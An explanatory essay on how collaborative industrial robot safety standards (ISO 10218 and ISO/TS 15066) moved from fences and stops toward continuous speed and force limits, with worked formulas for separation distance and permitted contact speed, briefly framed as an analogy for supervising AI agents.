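# Collaborative robot standards: from stopping to continuous speed and force limits, and whether AI supervision should follow

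## From fences and stops to speed and force limits: the standards from 2006 to 2025

Collaborative robot standards are the safety rules for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The main ones come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 of its standard ISO 10218 is for the companies that build robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that combine a robot, a tool and a task into a working installation. In 2016 ISO published a companion technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which dealt only with shared workspaces. In 2025 it merged most of that specification into a new edition of ISO 10218.

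Suppose a robot arm is packing boxes, a carton jams within its reach, and a worker wants to pull it out. Under a fence rule, she has to open a gate, which triggers a switch, and the safety system halts the arm. She clears the jam, leaves, closes the gate, resets the system and restarts the robot. Under a limit rule, there may be no fence. A scanner may track how close she is while the arm slows down, or the arm may move so slowly and push so weakly that a bump against her forearm stays below a set force. The arm keeps packing while her hand is in its space and halts only if a measured distance, speed or force passes its limit. This second arrangement is continuous limiting, in which the system keeps running while a safety system holds some monitored quantity within a limit.

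People who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools or machines, face a similar choice. They can halt an agent when it does something doubtful, or let it run within limits. Written rules for factory robots have addressed this choice for two decades, and how useful the comparison is depends on what those rules require.

### Stops, and how reliable they have to be

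A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, usually with a red button, to avert or reduce a danger. The safety system triggers a protective stop automatically when a protective condition is broken, such as when the worker opens the gate. The current edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses for these two stops and for the normal stop that ends ordinary operation.

Stops also differ in what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts them into three categories. In a category 0 stop, power to the motors is cut at once and the brakes bring the arm to rest. In a category 1 stop, the controller slows the arm to a halt under power and then cuts the power. In a category 2 stop, the controller stops the arm but leaves the power on so that work can resume quickly. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. After a category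 2 stop, the powered arm can start to move again. A monitored standstill addresses this risk by having the safety system check that the arm stays still while the power is on.

All of this relies on switches, sensors and electronics that can fail. Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously, from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to e, the highest. PL d requires an average rate below one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, compared with one per 100,000 hours for PL b, which is a little over eleven years of running day and night. The robot standards treat PL d as interchangeable with SIL 2 on a parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL).

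The control system's grade matters more under continuous limiting than behind a fence, because a fence still keeps most people out when the electronics fail, while a speed limit works only as long as the control system enforces it. In the introduction to ISO/TS 15066, ISO (2016) calls the integrity of the safety-related control system "of major importance" when that system controls speed and force.

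### The editions of 2006 and 2011

The fullest published comparison of the editions is a preprint by five researchers at the Technical University of Ostrava, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). They compared the 2011 and 2025 texts clause by clause, sorted the changes into technical, structural and terminological ones, and chose a representative selection through discussion. The preprint is useful on structure but inaccurate in places. For example, one table lists clauses of ISO/TS 15066 and of the 2025 edition under the headings of other documents. The comparison therefore needs to be checked against ISO's own contents lists and introductions.

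Hartmann and colleagues begin the history in 2006, when Part 1 of ISO 10218 first appeared. According to its catalogue record, ISO (2006) replaced a single standard, ISO 10218:1992. The new Part 1 was short, at 27 pages. Its contents list includes separate clauses on stopping functions, reduced speed control and requirements for collaborative operation. So the idea that a robot might run with a person nearby was in Part 1 from the first edition.

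Later accounts commonly attribute three fixed limits for collaborative work to that edition: a speed of 0.25 metres per second, a mechanical power of 80 watts and a force of 150 newtons. These figures are second-hand, and neither ISO's catalogue record nor the contents list confirms them. If they are right, the 2006 approach was much cruder than what came later, because a fixed limit takes no account of whether the arm hits a thigh or a face, or whether it is holding something soft or sharp.

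ISO (2011) issued the second edition of Part 1 in July 2011, and the first edition of Part 2 came out the same year. Hartmann and colleagues write in their introduction that this edition did not address collaborative robotics. Their own comparison shows otherwise, because it records that the 2011 text defined collaborative operation and that Part 2 listed four methods for it:

- Safety-rated monitored stop, now called monitored standstill. The robot halts before the person enters the shared space, and the safety system checks that it stays still while she is there.
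- Hand guiding. The person leads the arm with a control mounted on or near the tool, and the arm moves only on that command.
- Speed and separation monitoring (SSM). The robot may move only while it is far enough from any person to stop before contact.
- Power and force limiting (PFL). Contact is allowed, but its force and pressure must stay below set limits.

Only SSM and PFL let the robot continue its own program while somebody is close by. The robot stays still during a monitored stop, and a person controls its movement during hand guiding. SSM rules out any contact with a moving robot, so the robot must be able to stop in time. PFL accepts that the arm will sometimes touch somebody and relies on the contact being mild. Much of the argument about whether limits can replace a halt depends on this difference, which a phrase like "speed and force limits" tends to hide.

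According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 2 of the 2011 edition named the four methods in a brief clause but did not explain how to implement them. An integrator could tell from that clause that SSM was permissible, but not how many metres of separation a given robot needed.

### The 2016 specification

ISO/TS 15066 supplied the missing numbers. ISO gave an economic reason for the specification. Robot installations traditionally keep people out of the area while the robot is active, so many operations that need some human intervention cannot be automated with robots. A shared workspace was meant to combine people's skill at imprecise tasks with robots' precision, power and endurance.

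The document kept the four methods of 2011. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023), two papers on robot control, both list the same four. Judging by the document's page counts, most of the new work went into SSM and PFL, the two methods that keep the robot moving. Of its 33 pages, SSM has five and PFL four, and a further twelve go to an annex of limits for contact with the human body. The monitored stop and hand guiding take up about one page each.

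For SSM, the specification gave formulas for the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a moving robot and a person at a given moment. The formulas account for how quickly the system reacts and how fast the person may be walking. For PFL, it set limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body, based on research into what contact people can tolerate. It also distinguished two kinds of contact. Transient contact is a brief impact from which the struck body part can recoil, as when a robot arm knocks a hand aside in free air. Quasi-static contact traps or squeezes a body part against something, as when the arm presses a hand onto a table.

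In practice, engineers usually convert these force limits into speed limits. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes how they calculate the maximum speed from the permissible force, the springiness of the body part and its effective mass (the share of its mass that takes part in the collision). The *Energy Tank* paper notes that the speed limit can make the robot so slow that the whole installation performs poorly.

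The text was a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. ISO warned in 2016 that collaborative operation was a developing field and that it expected the power and force values to change in later editions. Hartmann and colleagues report that integrators nevertheless used the specification as the de facto standard for nearly a decade.

### The 2025 edition

The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that the revision took almost eight years. Roberta Nelson Shea, who convened the ISO working group, is also the global technical compliance officer of Universal Robots, which makes collaborative robot arms. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* quotes her as saying that the update brings "much-needed clarity and structure". Companies commonly send people to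 write the standards that will govern them. This does not discredit the result, but it is a reason to look at the clauses rather than the announcements.

The most visible change in the 2025 edition is its vocabulary. It replaces the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation" with "collaborative application", meaning a robot task designed and checked for sharing space with people. ISO gives the reason: "Only the application can be developed, verified and validated as a collaborative application." An application includes the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. A light, slow arm may be harmless with an empty gripper and dangerous with a blade in it. In the introduction to Part 2, ISO (2025) contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is a small load but can do harm, with a box of paper tissues, which is a larger load but cannot. Buying a robot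 with the right label therefore does not ensure safety, which the integrator has to establish for each task.

That duty has become more specific. Hartmann and colleagues report that integrators must now assess each possible contact between the moving parts and a person, with particular attention to the face and head. For PFL, they must also make contact less dangerous, for example by rounding edges, enlarging the contact surface or covering it with soft material. The general risk assessment must now consider 22 tasks, up from 10, ranging from commissioning to disposal.

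A second change is that the monitored standstill, one of the four methods of collaboration in 2011, became a general safety function in 2025, which any installation can use, fenced or not. The clause on collaborative applications in Part 2 now contains only hand guiding, SSM and PFL, and IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, lists the same three. Hartmann and colleagues describe the monitored standstill as completely missing from the 2011 edition, but one of their own tables lists a monitored stop there, so it is fairer to say that ISO renamed it and widened its use. Speed monitoring is also a separate safety function, in which the safety system continuously checks the speed of the moving parts against a set limit.

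Two further functions, which Hartmann and colleagues also count as new, limit stopping time and stopping distance. How far an arm travels after a stop command depends on its speed, load and extension. If an integrator sets a stopping distance limit of, say, 300 millimetres, the function must keep the robot in a state from which it can always halt within that distance, which in practice means continuously limiting its speed. For robots without these functions, the manufacturer still follows the older procedure of measuring stopping time and distance at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, load and extension.

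ISO also divided robots into two classes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a Class I robot has a moving arm of at most 10 kilograms, can exert at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag) and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits belongs to Class II. The safety functions of a Class II robot must generally reach PL d or SIL 2, as the 2011 edition required for all robots. For Class I, PL b or SIL 1 is enough. A binding annex specifies how to measure the maximum force.

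These thresholds determine how reliable a robot's safety controls must be, not how much force or speed is safe in contact. The reasoning is that a failed safety function matters less on a robot too weak and slow to do much damage. IBF Solutions expects the great majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II. Even for that class, the rules have loosened in one respect. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview with the automation company's specialists, explains that the earlier edition required PL d together with a "category 3" architecture, which is a way of building the control circuit and is unrelated to the stop categories. The new edition no longer requires that architecture if the probability of dangerous failure is low enough. The interviewees ask whether single-channel safety systems, which lack a second independent circuit, will now come to robotics.

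Finally, somebody can change a limit that is set in software. The 2025 edition has rules for setting these limits, including checksums that reveal an altered configuration, and rules for safety messages that arrive late, corrupted or disguised. It also requires an assessment of cyber threats, which the 2011 edition did not cover. Hartmann and colleagues warn that an intruder who reprograms a robot or switches off its safety functions can cause movements that nobody near it expects. The interlock on a fence's gate has an equivalent weakness, but the fence itself does not.

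### Stops in every edition

The texts of the standards do not show an overall move from stopping to limiting. Hartmann and colleagues suggest such a move when they say that the new vocabulary reflects a "potential transition from physical stops to software-monitored limits".

| Text | Stopping | Limits and shared work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2006 | Stopping functions (5.5) | Reduced speed control (5.6); collaborative operation (5.10) |
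| ISO 10218:2011 | Emergency stop, protective stop and monitored stop (Part 1: 5.5.2, 5.5.3, 5.10.2) | Four methods of collaboration (Part 2: 5.11) |
| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | Stopping functions (5.4.3); monitored stop (5.5.2) | SSM (5.5.4); PFL (5.5.5) |
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Emergency, protective and normal stop (5.4); monitored standstill (5.5.5) | Speed monitoring (5.5.3); limits on stopping time and distance (5.5.6, 5.5.7); SSM and PFL (5.10) |
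| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Emergency, protective and normal stop (5.6); monitored standstill (5.5.8) | Speed monitoring (5.5.6); SSM (5.14.5); PFL (5.14.6) |

Every edition of the standards includes stops, and the newest covers them in more detail than the oldest, but what triggers them has changed. A fenced robot stops as soon as somebody opens the gate, whatever it is doing. Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the robot stops when a person is closer than the required distance. This stop comes later and often doesn't happen at all, because the person turns away or the robot slows down first. Under power and force limiting (PFL), a person may touch the arm without causing a stop, and the robot stops only if its speed or force exceeds a limit. During a monitored standstill, movement triggers the stop.

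SSM depends on the stop as heavily as a fence does. The protective separation distance is meant to be long enough for the robot to come to rest within it. If the brakes are weaker than the calculation assumes, the robot will still be moving when it reaches the person, however accurately the scanner measured the gap. PFL depends on the stop less, because the first contact should be tolerable even if the arm never halts. It still needs a stop in case the speed control fails and the arm begins to exceed the limit that made the contact tolerable.

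The standards also don't treat a halted robot as automatically safe. An arm that loses power can sag under its own weight, and the 2025 edition requires manufacturers to keep it in a safe position when the power fails and to deal with stored energy. An arm that halts while pressing somebody against a table keeps that person trapped. The 2006 and 2025 editions both have a clause on moving the robot without drive power, which is the way to free that person.

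### Which parts bind

ISO standards distinguish between normative text, which contains requirements, and informative text, which offers guidance. In Part 2, the annexes for the two methods of continuous limiting differ in status, according to ISO's contents list. Annex L, on the separation distance for SSM, is normative. Annex M, with the limits for quasi-static and transient contact, and Annex N, on how to validate a PFL application, are informative. Annex C, which contains the minimum performance levels for safety functions, is normative.

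Hartmann and colleagues report the same status for each of these annexes. Elsewhere, however, they call methods that used to be recommendations "mandatory components" and say that the measurements of Annex N are mandatory too. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because by their account the normative main text requires integrators to assess contacts, measure forces and pressures, and state in the handbook the limits they used. It also refers to Annex M for the figures. An integrator therefore has to respect some limit for each contact and show by measurement that the application does so. The numbers in Annex M are the obvious choice, and departing from them would need some justification, but they remain guidance, as they were in ISO/TS 15066, where they also appeared in an informative annex.

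The formula for SSM, the method that ends in a stop, is binding. The tables of permitted force and pressure for PFL are only advice, which is a little odd because under PFL the robot may strike somebody. One likely reason is that an engineer can measure stopping distance on the machine, while tolerance of contact varies from person to person and experiments to measure it are still going on.

A standard is not law by itself. Hartmann and colleagues describe the new Part 1 as a global document without mandatory regional endorsement, unlike the 2011 edition. However, CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, published Part 2, ISO (2025), as the European standard EN ISO 10218-2 in March 2025, replacing the European version of 2011. According to an annex reproduced in the Slovak edition, Úrad pre normalizáciu, metrológiu a skúšobníctvo Slovenskej republiky's *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025),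 the standard is one voluntary means of meeting the essential requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, an installation that complies with its normative clauses is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the directive. A company may also show in another way that its installation meets them. Following the figures in Annex M does not create a separate presumption, because the presumption depends on complying with the normative clauses.

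Compliance adds work and expense, but there is little evidence on how much. Hartmann and colleagues expect longer commissioning, spending on special measuring equipment and more paperwork, even for simple applications, and they think this could slow the spread of shared workspaces where sharing is not strictly necessary. They also expect SSM or plain separation to remain the better choice wherever the work needs higher speeds. However, they predict only a mild effect on the market, because the leading manufacturers followed the drafts and had already adopted much of the content. They based these forecasts on the text of the standard and did not survey any integrators.

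### Where the rules apply

The standards cover only industrial environments, which by ISO's definition include laboratories, warehouses and logistics as well as factories. ISO's page for Part 2 (ISO, 2025) excludes medical and military robots, consumer products, and service robots that the public can access. It also excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access to an installation, so the people covered are working adults.

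Much of what the limits assume depends on this restriction. A worker in such a place has an employer who is responsible for her safety, and the integrator must supply a handbook that covers the shared task in detail. For SSM the handbook must give the number of people and the stopping distances, and for PFL the masses, contact areas and body limits. A child in a shop or a patient in a care home has no such employer or handbook, and meeting every clause of ISO 10218 in a warehouse does not mean a robot has met any standard for being near them. ISO did acknowledge in 2016 that the safety principles of ISO/TS 15066 could be useful in other areas of robotics.

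ISO 10218 covers mobile robots only in part. Its 2025 definition of an industrial robot includes an arm fixed to a mobile platform, which Hartmann and colleagues treat in one table as an extension of the scope. However, the scope clause of Part 2 excludes the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a platform or a driverless truck. An integrator who puts an arm on a moving cart can therefore use ISO 10218 for what the arm does, but needs other standards for the hazards of driving it around.

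## How a safe distance and a safe contact speed are calculated

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) and power and force limiting (PFL) each use one short formula. The SSM formula gives the smallest distance allowed between a moving arm and a person, and the PFL formula gives the highest speed at which the arm may touch a person. The integrator calculates both from a few properties of the robot and values from the standards.

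### The protective separation distance

Suppose the worker on the packing line walks towards the arm while it is moving. The safety system needs a moment to detect her and command a stop, the arm then needs time to brake, and she keeps walking all the while. The gap has to absorb everything the two of them travel before the arm is still, plus a margin for what the sensors cannot locate exactly. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, discuss in detail the equation that ISO/TS 15066 gives for this gap:

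S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

- v_h × (t_r + t_s) is the distance the person covers. Her speed towards the robot is v_h, the system's reaction time is t_r, and the arm's braking time is t_s. If the sensors do not measure her speed, engineers take a fixed value from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective sensors. It is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, or 2.0 metres per second for gaps of less than half a metre, where she may be reaching with her hand.
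- v_r × t_r is the distance the robot covers at its speed v_r during the reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- B is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion allowance, which is how far a part of the body can get past a sensor before the sensor registers it. For a light curtain that detects objects d millimetres thick, the allowance is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, so a curtain that detects 30-millimetre objects needs 128 millimetres.
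- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

ISO allows the distance to be either fixed or variable. If it is fixed, the integrator calculates it once for the worst case, and the scanner monitors a single boundary. If it is variable, the safety system recalculates it as the arm's speed changes.

The table shows the sum for two arm speeds. In both cases, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds, and C, Z_d and Z_r total 0.3 metres. The arm slows at a steady rate, so its braking distance is half its initial speed multiplied by its braking time.

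| Term | Arm at 1.0 m/s, braking in 0.3 s | Arm at 0.25 m/s, braking in 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
| Intrusion and uncertainties | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.19 m | 0.66 m |

Cutting the arm's speed to a quarter reduces the required gap by a little less than half, mostly because the worker has less time to walk while a slower arm brakes. However slowly the arm moves, the gap never falls below 0.46 metres, which is the allowances plus the distance she walks during the reaction time. With these figures, SSM could never let her free a jammed carton by hand while the arm beside it was still moving, so the integrator would need PFL for that task.

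A reaction time of 0.1 seconds is also optimistic for a system assembled from separate parts. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) describe a prototype they built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) while ISO was drafting the specification. They hung a robot from a rail, put two laser scanners about 40 centimetres above the floor, and pushed a mannequin on a wheeled platform towards the arm.

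The team ran the arm past a very fast light-beam sensor at speeds of up to 2.0 metres per second and recorded where it stopped. After the sensor's signal, the arm travelled about 8 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second and about 63 centimetres at 2.0 metres per second, so four times the speed took nearly eight times the distance. The robot needed 0.11 seconds to respond to the signal, and detection added 0.25 seconds when the team replaced the light beam with the laser scanners. The team used 0.41 seconds in the formula to allow for measurement error and noted that a real installation would have to react faster.

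One calculation gives a separation distance of 2.15 metres for an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second and a person moving at 2.0 metres per second. It includes a 0.9-metre allowance for the person but omits the 0.25 metres that the same authors allowed elsewhere for the robot. With both allowances, the distance would be 2.40 metres.

In the trials, the arm stopped in time at 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second. At 2.0 metres per second, it was still moving when the gap was down to 1.15 metres. The team counted this as contact because the 1.15 metres covers the dimensions of the person and the arm, and position errors. Szabo and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the mannequin's position could explain the overshoot. The missing 0.25 metres may also have contributed if the software used the same sum, although the arm did stop in time in the slower trials.

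The formula's two uncertainty terms allow for small errors in locating a person, but not for sensors missing the person entirely. In the NIST testbed, one person could block the scanners' view of another. The software also ignored any spot where an object had stood when it recorded the background, so if somebody moved the object, a person could enter through that spot undetected. A larger calculated distance doesn't help in these cases, because the system never commands a stop.

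### Why the distance depends on the stop

SSM is a form of continuous limiting, because the required gap rises and falls with the arm's speed. An arm that slows down early can keep working with a person at a distance that would have stopped it at full speed. In the example above, a worker 0.9 metres away would trigger a protective stop if the arm were moving at 1.0 metres per second, but not at 0.25.

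However, the limit depends on how quickly the robot stops, because the first three terms of the sum all describe what happens before the arm comes to rest. If the brakes in the first example have worn, so that the arm takes 0.6 seconds to stop from 1.0 metres per second instead of 0.3, the correct distance is 1.82 metres, but the system still triggers the stop at 1.19. A worker who keeps walking will meet the arm while it is still moving at about 0.3 metres per second, even if the whole 0.3 metres of allowances was available as spare room.

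The draft rule that the NIST team tested in 2011 provided for stopping the arm but not for slowing it. It also ignored the direction in which a person was walking, so when she walked away, the arm stayed stopped until the gap was large enough again. The team added a slowing option because a slower arm needs less separation and because a person who sees the arm slow down knows that the system has detected her.

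*Safe physical HRI* (2019) later proposed a calculation that doesn't require the robot to stop. The robot brakes only until it is slow enough for contact to be tolerable under PFL, so the separation distance has to cover the change from full speed to that reduced speed. In the paper's example, this distance is 0.73 metres. The method still depends on the arm slowing as quickly as the calculation assumes, and on contact at the reduced speed being tolerable.

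### From a force limit to a speed limit

PFL limits force, but a controller has to choose a speed before contact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed. They report that the 2025 edition adopted the method unchanged in its Annex M.

The method treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, m_r, is the effective mass of the robot, and the other, m_h, is that of the struck body part. The spring represents the soft tissue, and its stiffness k is the force needed to compress the tissue by a given amount. The speed limit follows in four steps:

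1. The arm, moving at speed v, meets a hand at rest. The tissue compresses, which slows the arm and pushes the hand along, until both are moving at the same speed. Total momentum stays the same, so that common speed is v × m_r / (m_r + m_h). At this instant the tissue is at its most compressed and the force is at its peak.
2. Before contact, the arm had a kinetic energy of ½ × m_r × v². At the peak, the arm and the hand together have less, and the difference comes to ½ × m × v². Here m is the reduced mass, m_r × m_h / (m_r + m_h), which is always smaller than either of the two masses.
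3. The missing energy is now in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F² / (2 × k).
4. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives v = F / √(k × m). With the permitted force as F, this is the highest permitted speed.

Doubling the permitted force doubles the permitted speed. Stiffness and mass matter less because they are under the square root, so either would have to fall to a quarter of its value to double the permitted speed.

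*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) uses the specification's force limits for the back of the hand, which are 280 newtons in the first half second of contact and 140 newtons after that. The stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre, so pressing the tissue in by one millimetre takes 75 newtons. The effective mass of a hand is 0.6 kilograms.

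If a robot with an effective mass of 9.5 kilograms strikes that hand in free air, the reduced mass is 9.5 × 0.6 / 10.1, or 0.56 kilograms. The contact is transient, so the limit is 280 newtons, and the permitted speed is 280 / √(75,000 × 0.56), or about 1.36 metres per second. That is faster than the arm in the SSM example, which had to keep 1.19 metres away from the same worker.

If the hand is lying on a table and the arm comes down on it, the hand cannot recoil. In the formula it then counts as part of a very heavy body, so the reduced mass becomes the full 9.5 kilograms of the robot. The limit for lasting contact is 140 newtons, so the permitted speed falls to 140 / √(75,000 × 9.5), or about 0.17 metres per second. The robot has to move eight times more slowly, by a factor of two because the force limit is halved and by a factor of about four because the hand cannot recoil.

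Recoil matters so much because a hand that is free to move absorbs only a small part of the arm's energy. At 1.36 metres per second the arm carries almost 9 joules, but only about half a joule goes into compressing the hand. The rest remains kinetic energy, and the hand moves off with the arm at nearly 1.3 metres per second. In the trapped case the arm carries only 0.13 joules, and all of it goes into compressing the hand.

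So the permitted speed depends heavily on what is behind the hand. A hand that moves off at 1.3 metres per second may hit the edge of a carton a few centimetres away, turning a free contact into a trapped one. Zanella and colleagues point out that a heavy robot's remaining energy can cause such secondary movements, which the formula leaves out. The integrator therefore has to examine the whole workspace and apply the lower speed wherever the arm could trap a hand.

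### Three speed limits for one trapped hand

The published sources disagree on how to apply the formula to a trapped hand. The table gives the results for the 9.5-kilogram robot.

| Contact | Force limit | Mass in the formula | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand free to recoil | 280 N | 0.56 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand trapped, masses unchanged | 140 N | 0.56 kg | 0.68 m/s |
| Hand trapped, limit for the first half second | 280 N | 9.5 kg | 0.33 m/s |
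| Hand trapped, limit for lasting contact | 140 N | 9.5 kg | 0.17 m/s |

According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 follows the second row. It lowers the force limit for quasi-static contact but leaves the masses unchanged, as though the hand could still move. They warn that this may underestimate the danger. In the same spring model, an arm moving at 0.68 metres per second would indeed press on a trapped hand with about 570 newtons, four times the limit. They recommend the fourth row wherever trapping is possible.

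Svarny and colleagues calculate the last two rows for two collaborative arms. For the UR10e, which has about 30 kilograms of moving parts, they get a speed of 0.26 metres per second under the 280-newton limit and 0.13 under the 140-newton limit. For the lighter KUKA LBR iiwa, they get 0.32 and 0.16.

The timing of the force peak helps explain why both limits matter. With the hand figures above, the spring model reaches its peak about 4 milliseconds after first contact if the hand is free and about 18 milliseconds if it is trapped. Both times fall well within the first half second, so the higher limit applies to the peak. A protective stop with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds would come too late to affect the peak, so the arm must already be slow enough before it touches anyone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports the same problem with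 early versions of PFL, which stopped the robot when motor current indicated a contact but reacted too slowly to reduce the first spike of force by much.

Stopping the arm matters again after the force peaks, because a real arm's motors may keep pushing, whereas the formula treats the arm as a coasting mass. Whether the force on a trapped hand has dropped below 140 newtons after half a second depends on whether the arm has stopped or backed away by then.

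*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 tests in which a robot hit a certified force gauge at 0.4 metres per second, in conditions representing quasi-static contact. The average force was 98 newtons, below the limit of 140, but the spread was 44 newtons either way, so the average does not show that every contact stayed below the limit. The researchers attribute the spread partly to when the stop command took effect.

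### How well the model fits real collisions

The model treats the jointed robot arm and the jointed human body as two masses that move only along the line of impact. Some of the specification's mass values compensate for this simplification. According to Zanella and colleagues, an average man's forearm has a mass of about 1.4 kilograms, but the specification assigns it 2 kilograms because part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it. A thigh has a mass of about 10 kilograms, but the specification assigns it 75 kilograms, the mass of a whole person, because someone standing on a leg cannot draw it back. These corrections are rough, and Zanella and colleagues call for models that include the chain of bones and muscles, as well as contact at several points at once.

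Treating tissue as a spring of constant stiffness is another simplification, because real tissue gets stiffer as it compresses. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, a study funded by the German statutory accident insurance (DGUV), draws on tests with more than 100 volunteers. The researchers found that a correct assessment required new stiffness values. Errors in stiffness have a smaller effect on the permitted speed because the formula uses the square root of stiffness. If the tissue is twice as stiff as the integrator assumed, the permitted speed should be about 30 per cent lower.

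*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* raises a third objection, that the specification's assumption of a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart, is highly conservative. Zanella and colleagues answer that bouncing is irrelevant because it happens after the force has peaked. They are right within the spring model, where the force peaks when the arm and the hand reach the same speed. The objection would succeed only against the model as a whole, for instance if tissue absorbed much of the energy before the peak.

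### The robot's effective mass

More of the published criticism concerns the robot's mass. The specification lets the integrator calculate the robot's effective mass as half the total mass of its moving parts plus the payload, which is the tool and whatever it carries. An arm with 15 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram payload would have an effective mass of 7.5 + 2, or 9.5 kilograms, whatever its posture.

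The true value changes as the arm moves, because the share of its mass behind an impact depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Roboticists calculate this value, m, with the formula 1/m = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u, where u is the direction of impact, M describes the arm's inertia at its joints, and J converts joint movement into movement at the point of contact. Both M and J depend on posture.

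*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* describes the shortcut as conservative, meaning that it overestimates the robot's effective mass and so lowers the permitted speed. The *Energy Tank* paper likewise finds that it overestimates the mass in most cases. But Zanella and colleagues point out that in some postures the shortcut underestimates the effective mass, and the calculated speed is then too high to be safe.

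The error matters more when the hand is trapped than when it is free. In the worked example, doubling the robot's effective mass lowers the permitted speed for a free hand only from 1.36 to 1.34 metres per second, because the reduced mass depends mostly on the light hand. For a trapped hand, the same change lowers the permitted speed from 0.17 to 0.12 metres per second.

Zanella and colleagues find a similar pattern for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. They calculated its effective mass in postures across its workspace, in 20 directions each, and compared the resulting speed limits with those from the shortcut. On average, the shortcut lowered the limit by 10 per cent for a free hand and by nearly half for a trapped one. The calculations cover only one orientation of the robot's hand, without a tool, and the averages do not show how often the shortcut set the limit too high.

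Physical measurements also show errors in both directions. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, drove a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa straight down onto a force gauge, as if onto a hand on a table, more than 400 times each. At a given speed, the impact force varied by more than 100 per cent across the workspace, and was generally lower far from the robot's base and at greater heights. The specification's formula gives one force for the whole workspace, so its estimate was too high in some places and too low in others. The researchers conclude that relying on the formula can make work needlessly slow or even dangerous.

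They propose replacing the formula with a curve fitted to measurements. For each robot they measured impacts at 27 combinations of position and speed, fitted an equation to the results, and checked it against further impacts. At worst, the equation underestimated the force by less than 4 per cent for the UR10e and by a little over 9 per cent for the KUKA at the looser of its two safety settings. They suggest adding 10 per cent to every prediction as a margin. Each equation holds only for the robot, software and settings used in its measurements, so changing the gripper or safety setting could require a new set.

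### Contact area, padding and the unknown body part

Both force and pressure are limited, because the same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area. According to DGUV (2019), the pressure limit governs small contact areas, so the permitted force grows in proportion to the area. Above a certain area, the force limit governs, and the permitted force stops rising. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area from one to two square centimetres doubles the permitted speed, but that can hold only while the pressure limit governs. An integrator who rounds off a gripper's edges should therefore check which limit applies before raising the speed.

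Padding absorbs energy that would otherwise go into the tissue. In a 2022 study, Svarny and colleagues extended the formula to include a soft cover as a second spring. For a hand trapped by a UR10e, with a force limit of 140 newtons, a cover that compresses by 16 millimetres doubles the permitted speed from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second. The researchers also measured 2,250 collisions with three robots, with and without such covers. In some settings, a robot could move at up to four times the speed that the specification prescribes and stay within the force limits. But the results varied with the type of stop, the robot's reaction to the collision and the direction of impact, so they insist on measuring each installation on site.

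All these calculations assume that the integrator knows which part of the body the arm might hit. The *Safe physical HRI* paper, for example, calculates a speed limit of 0.50 metres per second for a blow to the chest from a robot with a mass of 23.9 kilograms, assuming a contact area of one square centimetre. It adds that the specification allows no energy-carrying contact with the head. The integrator therefore has to plan for contact with the face if the system cannot distinguish it from the chest.

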